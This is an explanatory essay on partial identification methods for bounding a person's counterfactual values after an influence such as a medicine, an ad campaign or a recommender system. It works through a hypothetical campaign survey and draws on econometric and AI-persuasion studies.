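# Bounding what a person would have valued without influence: partial identification instead of a single estimate

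## What is a person's counterfactual value, and what does it mean to bound it?

A drug, an advertising campaign or a recommender system can change what a person wants. Suppose a medicine has permanently changed what a patient wants, and no one recorded what she wanted before. People who have to act on her behalf may need to know what she would want today if she had never taken the medicine. A *value learner*, a system that infers what people value from their behaviour or statements and acts on the result, may need to know this too. This is an example of a *counterfactual value*, which is what a person would value now if a specified influence had not occurred.

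Nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the medicine. One can get a single answer by finding similar people who never took it and assuming that she would want what they want. The alternative is to report every answer that fits the data and the assumptions one can defend, usually as an interval. Econometricians call this *partial identification* and developed it for questions about wages, schooling and medical treatment. It also applies to values, because what someone would have wanted is missing from the data in the same way as what someone would have earned.

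### One value observed, one missing

The standard notation gives each person two *potential values*. Y1 is what the person would value now if the influence had occurred, and Y0 is what they would value now if it had not. In the simplest case, each is 1 if the person would want a certain thing and 0 if they would not. The effect of the influence on that person is Y1 − Y0, which is 1 if the influence makes them want the thing, −1 if it makes them not want it, and 0 if it makes no difference.

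A survey can record Y1 for people who underwent the influence (the *exposed*) and Y0 for people who did not (the *unexposed*). It can never record both for one person, because each person lives through only one of the two histories. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A textbook passage, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who will live four more years on the standard treatment but would die after one year if she had a new kind of surgery. If her doctors choose the standard treatment, they see her live four years but never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. Randomised trials have the same problem, because nobody can observe the outcome of treatment A for a person who received treatment B, however the researchers assigned the treatments (Dominitz and Manski, 2025,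 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*).

Y0 concerns the present. A patient who started a drug at 25 and is now 40 would have changed her mind about many things without it, so even a perfect record of her wants at 25 (a *baseline*) would not be her Y0. Y0 is also defined relative to a specific influence. What she would want now had she not taken the drug may differ from what she would want had she taken half the dose, and for some influences there may be no single answer to what a person would have wanted without them.

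### A campaign and 1,000 people

In a hypothetical case, a campaign for a product reaches 400 out of 1,000 people. Nobody asks any of the 1,000 about the product beforehand. A survey afterwards finds that 70% of the exposed people and 40% of the unexposed people want it.

| | People | Want the product now | Would want it now without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 400 | 280 (70%) | unknown (share *q*) |
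| Unexposed | 600 | 240 (40%) | 240 (40%) |

The unknown, *q*, is the share of exposed people who would have wanted the product if they had not been exposed. In symbols, this is the probability that Y0 = 1 among the exposed.

Even the bottom row of the table assumes that everyone answered the survey truthfully and that the campaign did not reach the 600 unexposed people through friends who had seen it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls a treatment *individualistic* when what one person receives does not affect the outcomes of others. Advertising often violates this condition, but the example assumes it holds so that the unexposed people's answers are their Y0.

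The survey results in the table could arise from very different values of *q*. If *q* is 40%, the campaign raised the number of exposed people who want the product from 160 to 280. If *q* is 70%, the campaign went to people who already liked the product and did not change the total number who want it.

### Why a bigger survey does not help

Suppose the 1,000 people are a random sample from a large city. The 40% figure for the unexposed is then also uncertain, because a different sample of 600 would have given a slightly different share. This uncertainty is called *sampling error*, and collecting more data reduces it. The usual margin of error is about four percentage points either way with 600 unexposed people, and about 0.4 of a point with 60,000.

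The bigger survey doesn't help in this way with *q*, because Y0 is missing for every exposed person it adds. Even with a million respondents, or the whole city, the two stories about the campaign would fit the data equally well. The problem is a lack of *identification*. Manski traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that we know the exact distribution the data come from, which no finite survey could reveal, and asking what would remain unknown. Whatever remains unknown is an identification problem.

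Dominitz and Manski add that only assumptions or a different type of data can help with such a problem. For people who refuse to state their income in a survey, that data might be tax or payroll records. For the exposed people, it might be a survey from before the campaign. From here on, we treat the shares in the table as exact, so all remaining uncertainty about *q* comes from lack of identification.

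### Filling the gap with one figure

*Imputation* means filling in missing values with constructed ones. The natural way to impute Y0 for the exposed people is to use the unexposed as a *comparison group*. Since 40% of the unexposed want the product, this method assumes that 40% of the exposed would have wanted it without the campaign. It therefore sets *q* = 40% and attributes the whole gap of 30 percentage points, or 120 people, to the campaign.

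Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, works out when an estimate of this sort is right. As the sample grows, the estimate settles on the true figure if, and only if, the average of the imputed values equals the average of the missing ones. Applied to the campaign, the condition reads

P(Y0 = 1 | exposed) = P(Y0 = 1 | unexposed).

The equation means that, without the campaign, the two groups would have wanted the product at the same rate. This is a form of what statisticians call the *missing at random* assumption, that whether a value is missing has nothing to do with what the value is. Manski describes it as untestable. A test would have to compare the two sides of the equation, and the left side, *q*, can't be observed.

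*Multiple imputation*, a more elaborate procedure that the statistician Donald Rubin recommended, does not remove the assumption. The analyst draws the missing values at random several times and compares the resulting estimates. For the campaign, one draw might have 163 of the exposed people wanting the product and the next 155, with an average near 160. Every draw uses the same assumed 40%, so the scatter between draws does not reflect uncertainty about that percentage. Manski shows that all the estimates converge on the same figure as the sample grows, whether or not that figure is true.

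The assumption would be very believable, and 40% would be a good estimate of *q*, if a coin toss had decided who saw the campaign. Manski names the ideal randomised experiment, with full compliance and no dropouts, as perhaps the only setting where researchers agree on this. Exposure to a campaign is not usually random, because advertisers aim at likely buyers and likely buyers pay attention to advertisements. Labour economists had the same problem when they studied wages in the 1970s. People take a job only if the pay is high enough, so observed wages are not a fair guide to what people without jobs would earn.

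The usual defence of this assumption is to match each exposed person with unexposed people of the same age, income and shopping history, and to impute the missing value from theirs. Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption becomes more plausible as the analyst records more background variables. Manski replied, and Dominitz and Manski repeat, that no general result supports this, since data can be missing at random given a short list of traits but not given a longer one. Matching may well help in a particular case, but the analyst has to argue for it in that case, because two shoppers with the same recorded traits may still differ in whatever made one of them click on the advertisement.

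Imputed values often have little evidence behind them. Dominitz and Manski describe an American election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents favoured Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled had responded. Putting his support among all voters at 54.4% assumes that nonrespondents favoured him at the same rate. Manski also quotes the US Census Bureau on its housing survey, where staff fill most gaps by copying an answer from a similar household. The Bureau says it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values". Dominitz and Manski also reviewed published machine learning research and found that researchers mostly imputed missing data on the assumption that they were missing at random. They found no case of anyone using weaker assumptions and reporting a range.

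### Reporting every figure that fits

A *point estimate* is a single figure for an unknown quantity, such as 40% for *q*. A *range*, which econometricians also call the *identified set*, contains all values of the unknown that would still fit the data and the stated assumptions if the data were unlimited. The range can be a single point, or it can cover every logically possible value, in which case the analyst has learned nothing about the unknown from the data and assumptions. Manski reserves the term partial identification for the cases in between.

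The limits of a range should be *sharp*, meaning the tightest that the data and assumptions imply. If the evidence places a stranger's age between 30 and 40, limits of 20 and 90 are correct but not sharp. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a range an *outer region*. She says it is often easier to compute and can be good enough for some questions, such as whether a policy does any harm.

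A range is also different from a confidence interval, which describes sampling error and shrinks towards a point as the sample grows. The range has no probabilities attached, because nothing in the data makes its middle more likely than its ends. A Bayesian statistician would object that an analyst usually has some sense of which values are more plausible and should state it as a probability distribution. Dominitz and Manski reply that when data are missing, analysts commonly have little credible basis for choosing one distribution over another. That seems right for the campaign as described, since nobody knows how it found its 400 people, but it would be less convincing if the advertiser had run ten similar campaigns and measured the results.

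### Where the approach came from

Economists and statisticians derived ranges long before they had a general method for doing so. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) starts its history with Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 found limits for the slope of a line when both variables are measured with error. Frisch saw that the data gave no reason to pick any one value between those limits. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed the statistics in Alfred Kinsey's studies of sexual behaviour and asked how far off an estimate could be if nothing is known about the people who do not answer. Cochran later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. These efforts stayed separate, and *Partial Identification in Applied Research* (Ho and Rosen, 2015) dates a unified literature only from Charles Manski's work at the end of the 1980s.

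That work started with a study of homeless people in Minneapolis by Irving Piliavin, a social work researcher at the University of Wisconsin. He wanted to know how likely someone homeless on one date was to be homeless six months later, but when he went back, he could not find some of the people. As Manski told Tamer (2019), in *The ET Interview*, Piliavin knew he could assume that the missing people were a random selection or adopt a statistical model of who goes missing. He believed neither, and in 1987 he asked whether there was another option.

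Manski spent part of that summer trying to loosen the existing models, gave up, and wrote down the law of total probability. The chance of still being homeless, over the whole group, is the chance among those found times the share found, plus the chance among those lost times the share lost. Piliavin's data settled three of those four quantities and were silent on the fourth. The campaign has the same structure. The share of all 1,000 people who would want the product without exposure is

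0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × *q*,

and *q* is the only term that the survey leaves open. Manski thanked Piliavin for the question in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), a discussion paper. In the version published in 1989 he showed that known limits on an outcome are enough to imply a simple bound on its average. He saw only later that counterfactual outcomes are missing data too, a connection for which he gives Rubin the credit.

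When Manski first presented the idea to other economists, Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client the bound. The client needs a point." Seminar audiences complained that you can't learn anything without assuming something. Hausman's remark has some force, since a client must eventually choose one action. But the client can choose without a point estimate, and one that rests on an assumption nobody believes leaves the client no better informed.

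Manski argues that the more an analyst assumes to reach a conclusion, the less credible the conclusion becomes, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. This follows logically when one assumption implies another. Anyone who assumes that *q* is exactly 40% also assumes that it lies between 30% and 50%, and so cannot be more confident of the exact figure than of the range. Comparing assumptions of different kinds is harder, and the law doesn't help with that. Manski concedes that *credible* is hard to define, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it in terms of *believable*, and *believable* in terms of *credible*. Tamer similarly worries that, because all empirical work in the social sciences rests on assumptions, it is unclear where to draw the line between plausible and implausible ones. He suggests relaxing the assumptions that researchers in a field find most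 controversial, and accepting that nobody can guard against everything.

An analyst in this tradition reports a series of results. The first uses only the data. For each later result, the analyst adds an explicit assumption and shows how much it narrows the range, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they accept. The imputed 40% comes at the end of such a series, where the assumptions are strong enough to leave only one possible value of *q*.

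## How wide is the range without a baseline, and how much does a baseline narrow it?

The first result in the series uses only the survey. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 exposed people might have wanted the product without the campaign, so *q* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The unexposed people's answers narrow the range only when the question is about all 1,000 people.

### The worst case

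The share of all 1,000 people who would want the product without the campaign is 0.24 + 0.4*q*, which ranges from 0.24 when *q* is 0 to 0.64 when *q* is 1. Economists call these limits *worst-case bounds*. They are sharp because the survey is consistent with any number of the 400 exposed people, from 0 to 400, wanting the product without the campaign.

The range has a width of 0.40, which is the share of people exposed. Something similar holds for scales with more than two points. If Y0 is a rating between a lowest value L and a highest value U, its average over everyone is at least

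P(unexposed) × (average among the unexposed) + P(exposed) × L

and at most the same expression with U in place of L. The difference between the two is P(exposed) × (U − L), or the exposed share times the length of the scale. The answers of the unexposed move the range up or down but have no effect on its width. With 40% exposed and a rating from 1 to 7, the width is 2.4 points.

An influence that reaches few people therefore leaves a narrow range for the population. If the campaign had reached only 50 of the 1,000, the width would be 0.05. If it had reached everyone, the range would cover the whole scale, and the survey would contain no information about Y0. Many influences on values do reach everyone. For example, a platform may show its recommendations to every user, which leaves no unexposed users for comparison.

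Some scales, such as the amount a person would pay for the product, have no upper end. The average then has no upper limit, because a single exposed person might have been willing to pay any sum. The median still has limits as long as fewer than half the people are exposed. If all 400 exposed people would have paid very little, the lower half of the population consists of them and the 100 lowest of the 600 unexposed. If all 400 would have paid a great deal, the lower half consists of the 500 lowest unexposed people. The median therefore lies between about the 17th and 83rd percentiles of what the unexposed would pay.

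The campaign's effect on the exposed is 0.70 − *q*, which runs from −0.30 to 0.70. The campaign may have won over 280 people or put off 120. Without further assumptions, no survey of this kind can rule out an effect of zero, because *q* could always equal the share who want the product now. The limits are still useful for some questions. For example, they show that at least a fifth of the population would want the product without the campaign. To learn more, an analyst can make assumptions about the direction of the influence or about who was exposed, which need no earlier record, or can look for a baseline.

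### Adding a baseline

Suppose a survey taken before the campaign found that 45% of the people the campaign later reached already wanted the product. To bound *q*, an analyst has to assume a limit on how far that share would have drifted without the campaign, as prices moved and rival products appeared. If the drift was at most 5 percentage points in either direction, *q* lies between 0.40 and 0.50. The width of the range falls from 1 to 0.10, and the campaign must have raised the share who want the product by 20 to 30 points.

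The narrowing depends on the cap as much as on the record. With a cap of 25 points, *q* could be 0.70 and the campaign might have had no effect. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, call caps of this sort *bounded-variation assumptions*. They developed them to study laws that let people carry guns, a subject on which dozens of studies had failed to agree, and applied them to Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Their assumptions limit how far an outcome may vary across time and place, and they come in three forms. For the campaign these are:

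- |*q* − 0.45| ≤ *a*, a cap on how far the exposed group would have drifted over time.
- |*q* − 0.40| ≤ *b*, a cap on how far the exposed and unexposed groups would differ now.
- |(*q* − 0.45) − (change among the unexposed)| ≤ *c*, a cap on how far the two groups' changes would differ.

The cap *b* needs no baseline. Setting it to zero gives the imputed 0.40 again, and setting it to 10 points gives a range of 0.30 to 0.50. The cap *c* needs a baseline for both groups. Suppose 38% of the unexposed wanted the product before the campaign, so their share rose by 2 points. If the exposed group's share would also have risen by 2 points without the campaign, *q* is 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*, and the assumption behind it *parallel trends*. If the two changes could have differed by up to 3 points, *q* lies between 0.44 and 0.50.

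This range excludes the 40% that came from imputation because the exposed group was already 7 points ahead of the unexposed group at baseline, before the campaign began. Imputation included that difference in the campaign's effect, which made the effect 30 points instead of 23.

### How large a departure to allow

An analyst who allows a 3-point departure from parallel trends has to justify that number. As Tamer notes, an analyst can also work in the opposite direction, starting with assumptions strong enough to give a single figure and then loosening them. Rambachan and Roth (2022) do this in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, using the groups' earlier history to decide how far to loosen the assumptions.

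Rambachan and Roth's method needs at least one more survey from before the influence. Suppose that before the baseline, the share who wanted the product rose by 4 points in the group that the campaign later reached and by 1 point in the other. The trends therefore differed by 3 points before the campaign. A *relative magnitudes* restriction assumes that, without the campaign, the later difference in trends would have been at most M times the largest earlier one. With M = 1 the limit is 3 points and *q* lies between 0.44 and 0.50. With M = 2 the range is 0.41 to 0.53. For the campaign to have had no effect, the later difference would have to be 23 points, nearly eight times the earlier one. Rambachan and Roth recommend reporting this *breakdown value*, the M at which a conclusion fails, so that readers can judge whether such a difference is believable.

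The relative magnitudes restriction suits cases where one-off shocks push the groups apart. If the worry is a slow trend, such as one group gradually getting richer, Rambachan and Roth suggest assuming that the difference in trends continues and limiting how much its slope can change. If the slope stays the same, the exposed group gains another 3 points on the unexposed, which puts *q* at 0.50. If the slope can change by up to 1 point, *q* is between 0.49 and 0.51. This range is much narrower than the one from relative magnitudes and has a different centre, so the choice of restriction matters and must be based on knowledge of what drives the groups apart.

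Rambachan and Roth applied relative magnitudes to a French tax cut. In July 2009 France reduced the value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%, and the economists Benzarti and Carloni compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms that the cut did not affect. Profits in the two groups had already moved differently between 2006 and 2007. With M = 1, and allowing for sampling error, Rambachan and Roth put the effect on log profits in 2009 between 0.07 and 0.31, a rise in profits of roughly 7% to 36%. The range begins to include zero at an M of about 2. I don't consider the positive effect secure, because France was in a deep recession in 2009 and a shock twice as large as any in the preceding years is plausible.

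For the average effect over the four years after the cut, the limits were about twice as far apart and included zero even at M = 1. The restriction caps how much further the groups may diverge in each period, and these amounts add up, so the range for what people would value without an influence is wider if the influence occurred long ago. For a group of patients who started a drug at 25 and are now 40, even a cap of 3 points a year would allow a departure of 45 points in either direction after 15 years.

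Other studies show how much depends on the yardstick. The survey article *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) includes an example on the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, which also has a breakdown value of about 2. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) applies the method to students' final grades after the release of ChatGPT. The range includes zero whether the researchers assume parallel trends, a steady difference in trends, or a departure as large as the largest one before the pandemic. They left the pandemic out of the yardstick so that its effects on grades would not inflate the allowed departure. That seems reasonable, but it requires a judgement about which past periods resemble the present one, and the grade data can't be used to test that judgement.

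The range can also be too narrow if the two groups changed by the same amount before the baseline. Suppose both had risen by 4 points, and the unexposed group then rose by 12 points during the campaign. The earlier difference between the groups' changes is zero, so multiplying it by any M still gives zero, and the method returns a single figure, 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57. Yet if the exposed group had continued its earlier trend, it would have risen by only 4 points, to 0.49. Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, argues that the difference between two such estimates should set the allowance. Here that difference is 8 points, which gives a range of 0.49 to 0.65. The comparison group lived through the same months but consists of different people, and the exposed group's own past may not show how it would have changed during the campaign. When the two estimates agree, the result depends less on which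 assumption is true.

This all assumes that the baseline was measured before the influence began. If teaser advertisements had already reached some people, the campaign caused part of the 45%. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) derives ranges that allow for such early effects, for a departure from parallel trends, or for both. If the teasers could have raised the share by up to 2 points, the uninfluenced baseline is between 43% and 45%, and the range for *q* widens from 0.44–0.50 to 0.42–0.50.

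### Working backwards from later behaviour

Sometimes no one surveyed people beforehand, but there is a long record of their later behaviour. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices. They simulated the users because they could not have checked the answers with real people. Each simulated user prefers some type of content, picks one item from each of ten successive selections, and drifts towards preferences that the available content satisfies more easily.

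The method first trains a neural network to estimate a user's initial preference from their later choices. The network learns to predict the user's first choice, and a formula for how preferences produce choices converts that prediction into an estimate of the preference. A second network starts from that estimate and simulates how the preference would have developed under a different recommender. For the uninfluenced case, the researchers used a recommender that shows content at random, which they present as an approximation to having no recommender. Using random content determines which counterfactual value they are estimating.

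The estimates of initial preferences were about as accurate as those of a benchmark that knew exactly how the simulated preferences change. The estimates of counterfactual preferences were somewhat less accurate. Carroll and colleagues suggest that errors from the first step carried over, and that the second network had to predict behaviour under a recommender unlike the ones it had trained on. The estimates still ranked an ordinary recommender and one with a penalty for shifting preferences in the correct order. The ordinary recommender had a true total of 6.33 and an estimated total of 8.91, while the penalised one had a true total of 16.05 and an estimated total of 14.87.

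What the method assumes is mostly in the choice formula. The chance that a user picks an item *x* is proportional to

(share of *x* in the selection) × exp(β × match between *x* and the user's preference),

where β sets how consistently users pick what they like. Carroll and colleagues take the form of this rule as known, and argue that without it, or some other assumption, the problem is too hard. A moderately wrong β did little damage in their tests, and a more seriously wrong one did more. They also point out that different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices, in which case the data cannot identify the right one. Their network avoids the difficulty by considering only beliefs of a certain mathematical shape. That worked in the simulation, where they could compare the result with the truth, but with real users it would amount to picking one member of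 the range without evidence against the others.

The simulated data also made the network's task easier. Every history began with the user's first choice, so the network learned from something close to a baseline. In half the histories, the recommender showed the full mix of content 80% of the time, so those histories were close to a comparison group. A platform that has kept its logs since each user signed up and has sometimes shown people a random selection could supply both. No similar data exist for patients whose records start after they took the drug.

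### Old records and memories

Older records can substitute for a missing baseline, but they usually measure something slightly different. Suppose shop records show that 30% of the exposed people had bought the product before the campaign. If everyone who bought it wanted it, at least 30% wanted it then. With up to 5 points of drift, *q* is at least 0.25. The records don't provide an upper limit, because people can want the product without buying it.

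Another option is to ask people now what they wanted then. *Factors influencing specialty choice and the effect of recall bias on findings* tests such recall against earlier answers. Irish medical students named their preferred specialty in their final year. As interns, they named it again and said whether it had changed since they graduated. Of the 174 who had named a preference the first time, 60 now named a different one. Of these 60, 36 said their choice had changed, 22 said it had not, and 2 could not remember. Another 13 reported a change although they had named the same specialty both times. In all, 35 of the 174, or 20%, were wrong about whether their preference had changed.

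An error rate like this gives a range for the baseline. Suppose 45% of exposed people recall having wanted the product before the campaign, and up to 20% of the whole group misremember. If all the errors are people who wrongly recall wanting it, the true baseline could be as low as 25%. If all the errors go the other way, it could be as high as 65%. Allowing for 5 points of drift in either direction gives a range for *q* of 0.20 to 0.70. This is half as wide as the range without a baseline, but it still barely includes the possibility that the campaign had no effect.

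The 20% may be too low for people whom a campaign has persuaded, since nobody had tried to change the graduates' minds. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* summarises earlier research which found that people reconstruct past feelings partly from how they see the events now, and that the more their view has changed, the less accurately they remember what they felt. If the same is true of wants, memory is least reliable for the people whom the influence changed most.

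But a bias in a known direction can narrow the range. If people remember their earlier preferences as closer to their present ones than they were, the recalled 45% is too high, because 70% of the exposed now want the product. The true baseline then lies between 25% and 45%. That lowers *q* to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the campaign must have raised the share by at least 20 points. The argument fails if people who know that a campaign targeted them exaggerate how much it changed their preferences. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the 13 graduates reported a change that had not happened.

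People may also remember changes better than levels. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found that participants recalled their earlier ratings at the wrong level but remembered fairly reliably whether things had got better or worse. In difference-in-differences, a recall error cancels out if it shifts both groups' baselines by the same amount. But if people anchor their memories on how they feel now, the errors won't be equal, because the campaign changed how only one group feels.

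The table gives the range for *q* under each kind of evidence and the resulting range for the share of all 1,000 people who would want the product without the campaign.

| Evidence | Assumption | Range for *q* | Width | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later survey, everyone exposed | None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Later survey, 40% exposed | None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Also purchase records for the exposed | Buyers wanted the product; drift of at most 5 points | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
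| Also a recalled baseline for the exposed | At most 20% misremember; drift of at most 5 points | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Also a recorded baseline for the exposed | Drift of at most 5 points | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| Also recorded baselines for both groups | Trends differ by at most 3 points | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Also recorded baselines for both groups | Equal trends | 0.47 | 0 | 0.43 |

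## Which weak assumptions narrow the range when there is no baseline?

Without a baseline, the survey leaves *q* anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst can narrow this range by assuming something about the direction of the influence, whom it reached, or how large its effect could have been. These assumptions are weaker than the one behind the imputed 40% because they rule out some values of *q* but still leave a range.

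### The direction of the influence

*Monotone response* is the assumption that the influence moved nobody against its own direction, so Y1 ≥ Y0 for every person. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) illustrates it with the American news channel Fox News. Under this assumption, anyone who would vote Republican without watching the channel would also do so after watching it.

Of the 400 people exposed to the campaign, 120 do not want the product now. If the campaign put nobody off, those 120 would not have wanted it without the campaign either. At most, the other 280 would have wanted it, so *q* is at most 0.70. The lower limit stays at 0, because the campaign might have won over all 280. This calculation doesn't use the unexposed people, so it also works for an influence that reached everyone, such as a platform's recommendations.

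Monotone response fails when there is backlash. In the experiment behind *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a sizeable group of conservative participants kept or raised their preferred defence budget in response to one chatbot's argument for lower spending. The limit on *q* still holds as long as the campaign put off no more people than it won over. If that is in doubt, the analyst can instead assume a maximum amount of backlash. For example, if the campaign put off at most 20 of the 400 people, *q* is at most 0.75.

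### Whom the influence reached

*Monotone selection* is the assumption that exposed people were, on average, at least as inclined that way to begin with as unexposed people. For the campaign it reads

P(Y0 = 1 | exposed) ≥ P(Y0 = 1 | unexposed).

The right side is 0.40, so *q* is at least 0.40. Imputation uses the same formula with an equals sign. The inequality is easier to believe than the equality here, since advertising tends to reach likely buyers.

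When an influence is aimed at the people least inclined towards a view, it is wrong to assume that, without the influence, they would have supported that view at least as much as other people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that covertly argued against whatever view each user held on universal basic income. The users it pushed towards basic income were mostly people who had opposed it at the start. An analyst with no record of their earlier views might make this assumption about them and be wrong.

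The same is often true of medicines. Doctors prescribe appetite suppressants to people with large appetites, so without the drug these patients would be less inclined to eat little than people who never took it. If the analyst knows that an influence was aimed at the people least inclined towards what it promotes, the inequality reverses. For the campaign, *q* would then be at most 0.40, and the campaign would have raised the share who want the product by at least 30 points.

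### Both assumptions together

Assuming both monotone response and monotone selection, *q* lies between 0.40 and 0.70. The campaign's effect on the exposed people is then between 0 and 30 percentage points, so it won over at most 120 more people than it put off.

The imputed 40% is the lower end of this range, so under these two assumptions the true figure cannot be lower, though someone who treats 40% as a best guess might expect the true figure to be about as likely to fall below it as above it. A value learner that relied on the imputed figure would attribute too many of the exposed people's wants to the campaign, unless *q* is exactly 40%.

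The same limits apply to the *persuasion rate*, which Jun and Lee define as the share of people an influence persuades among those who would not have done what it promotes without it. If *q* is 0.40, 240 of the exposed people would not have wanted the product without the campaign. The campaign persuaded 120 of them, so the persuasion rate is 50%. If *q* is 0.70, the rate is zero.

### Fifty-six television debates

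Manski introduced monotone response in 1997, and he and Pepper introduced monotone selection in 2000. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, applied both to televised election debates, using data from Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons. Le Pennec and Pons had studied 56 debates in 31 elections across seven countries and found no discernible effect on vote choices. They had to assume that, after adjusting for background variables, a debate's timing was unrelated to how settled voters were. Jun and Lee examined what could be inferred from the data without that assumption.

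Interviewers had asked each respondent before the election how they intended to vote, and after it how they had voted. The outcome, *vote choice consistency*, is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ or if the person was undecided at first. Jun and Lee treated people as unexposed if their first interview was in the three days before a debate, and as exposed if it was on the day of the debate or in the three days after. This gave them 42,136 observations.

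Consistency can measure persuasion because a lasting conversion raises it among people interviewed after the debate. Suppose a debate permanently converts a voter from candidate A to candidate B. If her first interview came before the debate, she said A and then voted for B, so her answers differ. If it came after the debate, she said B both times, so her answers match. A debate that helps an undecided voter choose also raises consistency among people interviewed afterward.

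Here, monotone response means that a debate never turns a match into a mismatch. Jun and Lee see confusion as the main threat to this assumption, because a debate might leave a supporter of A undecided for a while even though she eventually votes for A. They consider this implausible because debates give voters information. Short-lived persuasion would also violate the assumption. A voter might name B the day after a debate and return to A by election day. The debates took place 24 days before the election on average, which leaves time for this.

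The assumption would be much less plausible with a different definition of exposure. Jun and Lee discuss a study of Brazil's 1989 election that compared people with and without access to a biased debate broadcast. That broadcast could have drawn voters away from their original choice and so made them less consistent.

Monotone selection means that, even without a debate, the people interviewed later would have been at least as consistent as those interviewed earlier. This is plausible because they were closer to the election, when intentions are more settled. The window was also short, so interviewers probably did not reach a different kind of person after the debate. Jun and Lee found that gender, age, income, employment and education together did not significantly predict whether an interview fell before or after the debate.

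Consistency was 0.68 percentage points higher in the exposed group. If the timing of interviews had been random, this difference would estimate the debates' average effect. Under the two monotone assumptions, it is an upper limit, and the lower limit is zero. About 80% of the respondents would have been consistent without a debate. The persuasion rate covers only the remaining 20%, so its upper limit is higher, at 3.37%. That limit was 4.83% for people under 50 and 2.13% for older people. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper limits for the full sample to 1.60 points for the average effect and 7.91% for the persuasion rate.

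These limits apply to the effect of being interviewed after a debate, but some people in the exposed group had not watched one. Debates usually take place in the evening, so many people interviewed on the day of a debate had not yet had the chance. The effect of watching a debate could therefore be larger than 0.68 points.

Jun and Lee also show how to test the assumptions against data. If both hold, the exposed group cannot be less consistent than the unexposed group, except through sampling error. If the upper confidence limit on the persuasion rate is below zero, at least one assumption must be false, although the test doesn't show which. In the debate data this limit is 7.91%, so the test does not reject the assumptions.

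Passing the test only weakly supports the assumptions. In the campaign, the test could reject them only if exposed people wanted the product less often than unexposed people. If the campaign won over 160 people and put off 40, monotone response would be false, but 70% of exposed people and 40% of unexposed people would still say in the survey that they wanted the product.

### Capping the role of unrecorded traits

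Monotone selection requires the analyst to know which group was keener to begin with. An analyst who doesn't know this, but doubts that the groups differed much, can use a *sensitivity parameter*, Γ. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, define it using the odds of exposure, the chance of being exposed divided by the chance of not being exposed. Someone's unrecorded traits may make their odds higher or lower than the average among people with the same recorded traits, by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, unrecorded traits make no difference and imputation gives the right answer.

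The campaign survey recorded no traits, so the average odds are 400/600, or two to three. The unrecorded trait that matters for *q* is Y0 itself. Among people who would have wanted the product without the campaign, 400*q* saw it and 240 did not. Their odds of exposure, divided by the average odds, are

(400*q* / 240) ÷ (400 / 600) = *q* / 0.40.

Among people who would not have wanted it, 400(1 − *q*) saw the campaign and 360 did not, so the same calculation gives (1 − *q*) / 0.60. Both ratios must lie between 1/Γ and Γ.

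With Γ = 1.5, *q*/0.40 must lie between 0.67 and 1.5, so *q* is between 0.27 and 0.60. The other ratio, (1 − *q*)/0.60, allows 0.10 to 0.60, so it does not narrow the range further. With Γ = 2, the first ratio allows 0.20 to 0.80. The second must be at least 0.5, so 1 − *q* is at least 0.30, which narrows the range to 0.20 to 0.70.

The campaign had no effect on the total only if *q* is 0.70, so the breakdown value of Γ is 2. At that value, the odds of exposure for people who would not have wanted the product were one to three, half the average. Jin and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and others on smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield's group considered whether a hormone could explain the association and concluded that the hormone would have to be so strongly associated with smoking that no such factor could reasonably exist.

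Recorded traits can help in choosing Γ, although the survey does not determine its right value. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are under 40, and the campaign reached 50% of them and 30% of the older people. The overall odds of being reached are then 0.67. The odds for the younger people are 1, which is 1.5 times higher, and the odds for the older people are 0.43, which is lower by a factor of nearly 1.6. Choosing Γ = 1.5 would mean assuming that unrecorded traits mattered about as much as age. That may be too optimistic for an advertisement that people had to click on, because interest in the product probably affects clicking more than age does.

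The meaning of a given Γ also depends on how Γ is defined. An older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum uses a stricter condition, in which Γ limits the ratio between the odds of any two people with the same recorded traits. With Γ = 2, this model gives a range of 0.25 to 0.57 for the campaign, which excludes the possibility of no effect.

Γ can be combined with the monotone assumptions. With Γ = 1.5 and monotone selection, *q* lies between 0.40 and 0.60, so the campaign raised the share who want the product by at least 10 points.

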